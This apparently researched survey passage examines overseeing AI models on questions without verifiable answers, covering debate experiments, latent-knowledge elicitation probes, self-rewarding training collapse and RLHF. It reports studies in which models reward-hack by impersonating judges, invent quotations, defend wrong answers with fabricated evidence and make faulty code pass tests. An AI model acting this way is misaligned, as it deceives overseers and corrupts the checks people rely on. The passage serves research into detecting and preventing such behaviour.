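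The model arguing "yes" cites the 2.5% fall in mortality that Meyer and Wyse found, which would mean 500 fewer deaths. The judge can check both the percentage and the state's death count. The model arguing "no" replies that several of the expanding states also opened clinics that year, which may explain part of the fall. The judge can check when the clinics opened and whether the analysis adjusted for them. The model arguing "yes" reruns the analysis without those states and gets 2.2%, or 440 deaths, and the judge can have somebody run the same code.

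The "no" side then points out that this state has unusually few doctors, so newly insured people might have struggled to get treatment. It puts the effect at 1%, or 200 deaths. The judge can check the number of doctors, but not how much the shortage would have weakened the law, because the law never took effect. The "yes" side can cite states that expanded despite a similar shortage, and the "no" side can respond with another difference between those states and this one. However long the debate continues, the judge has to assume something about how this state would have responded.

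The debate still helped by removing an error that made the estimate 60 deaths too high. But it can't provide a basis for rewarding predictions of how many deaths the law would have prevented, because the same records are compatible with both 440 and 200.

Checking a few facts can even make a judge worse. The forum post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports debates on 106 questions about invented countries, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its rival's. The debaters had a page describing each fictional world. The judge had only the debate, but could ask another model whether the page supported particular statements. These are the shares of debates that the dishonest side won:

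| Statements the judge could check | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. When a check misled the smaller judge, it had usually confirmed a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side. The larger judge's mistakes more often came from the fact-checking model rejecting a true statement, which is partly a fault of the experiment. But irrelevant facts would be a problem in the Medicaid debate too, because every number in a misleading argument can be correct.

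The blockade question has an answer only because somebody wrote one. They concluded that the blockade helped the economy, mainly because the country's iron output later exceeded its earlier bronze output. This compares the economy before and after the blockade, but the blockade's effect depends on how the economy would have done without it.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In one group, each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, each participant questioned a single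 model that argued for one answer, whether right or wrong. This set-up is called consultancy, and accuracy under it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less conclusive. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point difference in final accuracy is within the margin of error. The debate group also had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, although a confidence-weighted vote among several judges raised it to 65.3%.

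Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Rhetorical tricks can also help the wrong side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used a trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training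 would select arguments in much the same way, by reinforcing whatever persuades the judge.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The strong model answered programming and logic problems, the critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points on their scale in three of five model pairings, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Letting the strong model and the critic reply to each other produced no measurable further improvement.

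This pattern is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but it suggests that critics will help little with unidentified effects, such as a patient's individual treatment effect (ITE). When several claims fit the trial data, a critic has no more evidence than the judge about which is right.

All of those debaters had fixed abilities. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead trained their debaters. One model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model determined its reward by judging whether its final answer was correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and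 no longer fell afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when they used the real answers as the reward.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. Against an even weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution. A careful judge can catch this by checking the solution, but has nothing to check when the critic makes a false claim about how a law would have worked. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the truth.

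### Debates about forecasts and causes

Few experiments have tested predictions close to the kind that concern an overseer here. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise their own. There was no judge, and no model had to defend an assigned side. When the three models came from different companies and had the same information, their average log loss, another proper score, fell from 0.501 to 0.481. This improvement has a p-value of 0.017, but it was one of four comparisons, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Three copies of one model did slightly worse after the exchange, though that could be chance.

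In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated causal questions from the CLadder benchmark. Their accuracy rose considerably, especially on the hardest problems, but they still struggled with counterfactual questions. Each CLadder question describes the causal relationships and gives the relevant probabilities, so the right answer can be calculated. The benchmark therefore tests whether models reason correctly from causal assumptions, whereas the models in the Medicaid debate disagree about the assumptions.

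*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions that had no known answer, even for the debaters, so it could measure which arguments persuaded the judge but not how often the judge was right.

### What the theory guarantees

The original proposal for debate included a proof that, under ideal play, a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems by watching a debate than by working alone. The debaters keep splitting the disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can decide directly.

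The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many difficult subclaims, so that even an opponent who knows there is an error somewhere can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to prevent this. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither model can find an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing from hiding one.

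Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if it finds an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The protocol rejects arguments that fail this condition, even when they are correct. One example is an argument that needs ten independent subclaims to be true. If each has a probability of 95%, the conclusion has a probability of about 60%, but at 90% each, it falls to about 35%.

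These results cover questions where the right answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with a limited number of human judgments. The theory assumes those judgments are correct. If the Medicaid debate ends with the question of whether the state would have responded like its neighbours, the theory guarantees only that the debate reaches the conclusion that follows from the judge's answer, which may be wrong.

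### Training on questions people can check

A developer can train a model on easier questions that have good labels and then use it on harder ones, instead of improving the judge. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, a developer could train a model to report the average effects of drugs that have been through trials, then ask it about the rejected law.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated how this could go wrong with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The developer trains a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter could learn to answer from the system's own information about the vault, or to predict what a person would believe after watching the footage. If people label only the cases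 they understand, both kinds of reporter would give the same answers throughout training, so the labels can't favour either. But if a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first kind would answer that the diamond is gone and the second that it is safe.

Mistakes in the labels make this worse. If experts label 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, training would favour a reporter that predicts the experts' beliefs over one that always gives the true answer, because the first would match every label and the other would fail to match 50.

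Using trial results as labels partly solves this problem. If a trial found that a drug didn't work when experts thought it would, a model that had learned to predict what experts expected would lose reward. Surprising results are therefore especially useful for training. But they don't rule out a model that predicts what people would believe after reading the trial's results. Such a model would be right about every well-run trial, and we couldn't tell from its training what it would report about a law that nobody will ever test.

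The argument also assumes that the model has learned the answer. That is plausible for the diamond and for some average effects, but the model may not have learned one patient's ITE, and then even honest reporting would not reveal it.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid labels altogether. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researcher gives a language model the same claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's internal activity each time. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to that activity, turns each recording into a probability. Let p⁺ be the probability for "yes" and p⁻ the probability for "no". The researcher adjusts the probe to minimise

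loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term applies the negation check from the coherence tests inside the model. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give a loss of 0.01, while 50% and 50% give 0.25.

This formula has no term for truth. A probe that detects whether a professor would agree with the claim can get just as low a loss, because the professor would agree with one answer and reject the other.

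Internal coherence maximisation, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for a set of true/false labels that fit together. It searches for labels with a high value of

(how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (penalty for contradictions)

A model can easily predict the next correct label after seeing many true statements labelled "true". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on labels that are easy to predict from one another has matched training on correct labels when the training set was small. But labels that follow a political ideology can also be consistent and easy to predict in this way.

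### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was often the most noticeable difference between the statements, about half of the statements were true, and every question had a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these features and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. These included a probe trained on the easy task of comparing two numbers, CCS, and "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. Earlier work had found that bootstrapping gives labels about as accurate as internal coherence maximisation with much less compute.

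The first test added a distraction that was more noticeable than truth. The model received a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and a remark that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, perhaps because these differences are less noticeable.

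Politics was a stronger distraction. Canavan and colleagues asked the model which public statements were accurate, using statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. With one exception, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. This is worrying for policy counterfactuals, because a claim that a law would have saved lives often has an obvious political leaning.

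The second test varied the share of correct examples. On mathematics, CCS got much worse when every training solution was correct but did about as well or better when every one was wrong, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. They also tested whether the methods could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, almost every method had at most a 75% chance of rating a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the probe trained on comparing numbers did better, reaching 87% with the larger model but 67% with the smaller one.

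The third test mixed mathematics with questions that have no objective answer. Half the data consisted of solutions to mathematics problems, and the other half of liberal or conservative claims about how things should be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

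relative confidence = ½ × (variance of the mathematics scores) / (variance of all scores)

This measure equals 100% if the mathematics scores are split equally between +1 and −1 and the political scores are all 0. It falls to 50% if the political scores are also split between +1 and −1. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that were good at separating correct from incorrect solutions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in a shorter account of the experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

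Two remedies sometimes helped. One combined many probes, in the hope that at least some would detect truth. The other trained a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy questions, so that the easy questions would rule out irrelevant features. In the political test, one combination of probes was the only method that followed accuracy more than ideology, but it failed a similar test on offensive online comments. No method did reliably well on all three challenges.

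These were small, older models that had to answer without reasoning first, and some methods may have failed the third test only because they learned to tell mathematics from politics. Current models might do better, but an overseer would find that hard to confirm on questions without answer keys. Canavan and colleagues needed answer keys to discover most of these failures, because without them, probes that track ideology look just as consistent and confident as probes that track the truth.

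### When the right answer is a range

The third test matters most for unidentified effects. In the 60/40 trial, the claim that the drug harms more than 20% of patients is either true or false, but the data can't show which. The correct report is that it harms between 0% and 40%. CCS discourages such a report, because assigning 50% to both "yes" and "no" gives the highest loss of any pair of probabilities that adds up to 100%. Internal coherence maximisation has to label the claim true or false. Both methods therefore tend to give a confident answer based on something other than the trial data.

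An overseer can get around this by asking what can be concluded from the data, such as whether the trial determines the share of patients harmed. That question has a provable answer and suits debate well. If one model claims that the drug harms exactly 10% of patients, its opponent can describe population A, where the drug harms 0%, and population B, where it harms 40%. The judge can confirm with simple arithmetic that both populations would produce the same recovery rates, 60% with the drug and 40% without it.

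Developers can also label many such questions correctly. They could simulate thousands of trials, calculate the possible range for each with Kallus's formulas, and train a model to report it. They should include plenty of average effects that the trials do identify, or the model could learn to answer "cannot be known" every time. There is some evidence that such labels help. When Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correct labels and gave it a target of 50% for the political claims, it separated right from wrong solutions and kept most of the political scores in between.

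Real policy questions are harder than these exercises because the range depends on which assumptions the overseer accepts. In the Medicaid example, if expansion would have cut deaths by 1% to 2.2%, it would have prevented 200 to 440 deaths a year. A judge can check that multiplication, but the 1% and 2.2% limits depend on assumptions about how the state would have responded.

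## What training does to a model when the reward has no outcome behind it

A check can work well for measuring a model and still fail as a reward. When researchers measure a model, nobody has selected its answers for passing the check. Training does select for passing, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. The model therefore drifts towards every kind of answer that passes the check, including wrong ones.

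Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, 54% of its answers are right and pass, and 4% are wrong and pass, so 93% of the passing answers are right. But on a question where the model never finds the right answer, every answer that passes is wrong. Training reinforces those answers, and the pass rate on that question climbs from 10% towards 100%.

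Developers without outcomes to train on have rewarded models for agreeing with their own other answers, for being confident, and for winning people's approval. Most experiments with the first two rewards use mathematics problems. The researchers keep the true answers out of training and use them only to measure the effects of training.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Suppose a model answers A in 60% of its attempts at a question and B in the rest. The developer collects three attempts and gives a reward of 1 to each one that matches the majority. An attempt that answers A misses the reward only if both of the others answer B. The chance of that is 16%, so its expected reward is 0.84. An attempt that answers B has an expected reward of 0.64. Training therefore makes A more common, which increases its advantage. Once the model answers A 80% of the time, the expected reward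 is 0.96 for A and 0.36 for B.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that this process ends with the model always giving its original majority answer, as long as the majority stays the same and each update makes it more common. If training ran to completion against one fixed majority answer, the result would be

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(1/β)

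where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model's previous version. With β = 1, repeating this takes the model from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97%. Real updates go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction.

The calculation is the same whether or not A is right. If the model splits 60/40 on every question and its majority answer is right on 80% of them, training raises its accuracy from 56% to 80%. The trained model consistently gives its original majority answer, including on the 20% of questions where that answer is wrong.

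He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's existing preference. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Training on this reward also removes information about the model's uncertainty. When asked whether a rejected health-insurance law would have prevented at least 300 deaths, a model might answer "yes" in 60% of its attempts because the evidence is mixed. After training, it would answer "yes" every time, despite having no new evidence.

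### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote over 32 attempts per problem. They used three sets of training problems and tested the model on separate competition questions. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's with all three sets, and with two of them it essentially matched the best result from training on true answers.

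On the third set, DAPO, a difficult collection of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Always giving the same answer gets the highest possible reward, because the model's attempts at a problem then always agree.

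He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by tuning the training settings for five different rewards. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, because each added word multiplies that probability by another number below one. Rewarding low uncertainty about each next word produced repetition, which is easy to predict. Models declined more slowly when trained with majority voting or with self-certainty, which rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform.

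Some models do not improve even early in training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained on 1,024 problems. With majority voting as the reward, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved, and they did so on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B, a general 3-billion-parameter model, improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

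Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. That is discouraging for policy counterfactuals, because no training text contains verified answers to them. A model's majority answer about what a rejected law would have done may be much less reliable than a mathematics model's majority answer to an algebra problem.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

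He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on problem sets of different sizes, for 600 steps each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising while majority answers became less accurate. This is surprising if training affects each problem separately, since the model's answers to each problem would then just move towards the majority answer for that problem.

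Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it by the parameters that problems share. In a language model, these might encode a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Ding's simplified model has yes-or-no questions, each with a parameter of its own, and one parameter that moves the answers to all of them in the same direction. With three attempts per question, the average push towards a question's majority answer, when the model gives that answer with probability p, is

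p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Suppose the model answers "yes" 60% of the time on half the questions and "no" 60% of the time on the other half. Each question pushes the shared parameter towards its majority answer with a strength of 0.048, so the two halves cancel out. If chance then moves every question two percentage points towards "yes", the first half gives "yes" 62% of the time and pushes with a strength of 0.057, while the other half gives "no" 58% of the time and pushes back with only 0.039. The shared parameter therefore moves further towards "yes", which widens the gap again. Once the model gives its majority answers more than about 79% of the time, small shifts shrink instead.

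Each question therefore has to become confident before the shared shift overturns it. Adding questions slows this down, because each one gets a smaller share of the training, but the shared parameter still receives a push from all of them. In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely above roughly

2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096 / starting push))

questions, where λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. For questions that start at 60%, this gives about 375 questions if λ is 0.1 and 94 if it is 0.2. Above the threshold, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model gave every question the same answer.

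Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. Redesigning the network to remove the shared direction prevented collapse, and adding it back caused collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but Ding did not test pretrained language models. A developer can't use the formula as a safety limit, because even in the small network, predictions made before training about whether most runs would collapse were right only 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse.

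### Methods that delay or prevent collapse

Several remedies make it harder for a model to agree with itself by giving one answer to everything. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, compare each answer with the majority answer to a reworded version of the question, or with the majority answer from a copy of the model that changes more slowly. Other remedies restrict the training questions or decide when to stop:

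| Remedy | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy peaks on 1% of the problems, set aside with their true answers | Close to peak accuracy on the other tests | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Record the original model's majority answers and never update them | Stable training, with similar accuracy to updating them | Shafayat and colleagues |
| Train only on the third of problems with the largest majorities | No collapse in three passes through the data | Shafayat and colleagues |
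| Train on no more than 128 problems | No collapse in 600 steps | He and colleagues |
| Use reworded questions or a slowly changing copy | Stable training, with an average gain of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods | Zhang and colleagues |

The gains from rewording vary by test. With rewording, Qwen3-8B reached 93.7% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting and 87.3% for training on true answers. On a harder competition, it scored 15.1% with rewording, compared with 15.8% for majority voting and 17.2% for training on true answers.

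Early stopping is the only remedy in the table that uses true answers. The others keep training stable but can't correct a mistake that the original model makes consistently. If a developer records A as the majority answer and never updates it, the model still moves from 60% to 100% A. Rewording the question helps if the wording caused the mistake, but not if the model has a false belief about how the law would have worked.

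Training the model further beforehand can also help. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics text, then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning that ended in the right answer. Majority voting, which had previously failed, then improved the model. Training on final solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. The worked reasoning gave the model outside knowledge, and nobody can assemble a similar set of verified solutions for individual treatment effects (ITEs).

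A developer can also reward steps of reasoning instead of final answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without labels to find the first mistake in a solution. When they used it as a reward, reward hacking was rarer and milder than with a similar model trained on labelled mistakes, but it still occurred. On a policy question, such a model might catch an arithmetic error, but probably not a false assumption about what the state would have done.

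Self-checking works best when checking is easier than answering. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge their own solutions. Around step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered while true performance kept improving. Anyone can check such a solution by doing the arithmetic, but a predicted individual treatment effect (ITE) can't be checked that way.

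### Rewarding answers that people approve of

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If people can't tell which answers are right, training can teach the model to be convincing rather than correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of RLHF using questions with known answers. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each answer. In another, it wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness.

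People also became worse at spotting the model's errors. In one version of the reading task, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41% of its answers before and 65% after. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the simple tests that people wrote to check them.

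The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. More time would help people judge an answer about a passage, because they could read the whole passage. It would help less with a claim about what a rejected law would have done, because reading cannot settle that.

Approval rewards can also change how models talk about politics. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training for user satisfaction increased vague, evasive wording by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2% on a test of political neutrality. In a shopping task, more than 80% of responses received the top rating after the same kind of training. Selecting answers can have a similar effect to training on them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers made models more persuasive by generating at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sending the one that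 a reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

### Judging advice by its simulated consequences

People might give better feedback on advice after seeing its consequences. Waiting for real consequences takes time and can expose people to harm, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. A model gives shopping advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and another language model simulates what happens next. The customer rates the advice only after learning, for example, whether the television has the 8K resolution they required.

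Liang and colleagues then tested two trained models on 200 people. One had learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated outcome. Utility was −1 if a purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the simulated outcome |
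|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction immediately after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both models, so a developer who measured nothing else would have missed the difference.

Liang and colleagues argue that this method can work even if the simulator is inaccurate or the adviser acts as its own simulator. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so the adviser can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. But this doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. In the shopping task, a list of each product's features determined whether a purchase was suitable. No such list exists for a law that was rejected. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the law would have led new clinics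 to open, training teaches the adviser to predict the same.

Ratings based on real consequences still don't verify claims about a treatment's effect, because a patient who recovers may give the top rating to "this drug cured you" even if she would have recovered without it.

### Warning signs when there are no answers

These failures were easy to see because the researchers had the true answers. If Shafayat and colleagues had trained their model on policy counterfactuals, the reward would still have risen to its maximum, but nobody could have measured the fall in accuracy, and a developer could easily have mistaken the collapse for success.

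Developers can detect some signs of collapse without knowing the true answers. When the model collapsed, Shafayat et al. saw a sudden jump in both the reward and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's. Developers can also watch for shorter answers, repetition, and identical replies to unrelated questions. If a model estimates that 100 very different laws would each have prevented 3,000 deaths, it has probably stopped analysing them. He et al. propose measuring the number of training steps before a model collapses, which they say requires no true answers. But they define collapse by how often the rewards match the true answers, so a developer without those answers would have to use one of the other signs instead.

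A gradual loss of uncertainty is harder to notice than a sudden collapse. A developer can look for it by saving the original model's answers and asking the same questions again during training. If the share of "yes" answers about a law rises from 60% to 100% without new evidence, training has made the model more confident for no good reason, though the comparison doesn't show whether "yes" is right.

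Training can fail even when a model's responses stay varied. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's reasoning was more varied than Qwen's during training on eight mathematics problems, yet Llama learned less that carried over to new problems. Much of the variety came from reasoning that didn't support the answer. Measuring variety only among responses whose reasoning did support the answer was more informative, but it relied on another language model to judge them. When Ding rewarded a balance between the two possible answers, both stayed equally common in the small network, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task.

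The best warning of declining accuracy would come from mixing in questions with known answers, such as average effects from unpublished trials or events that have just resolved. The developer should keep the answers out of training and make these questions look as much like the others as possible. The developer also needs enough of them, because a small set could miss a gradual decline. If a model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 questions and 2.5 points with 1,000.

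A fall in accuracy on these questions is a good reason to stop training, but a rise doesn't show that the other answers are improving. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all of its majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, all of its majority answers to those problems were wrong, and it was giving them more consistently. Its accuracy on two separate mathematics competitions rose during the same run.
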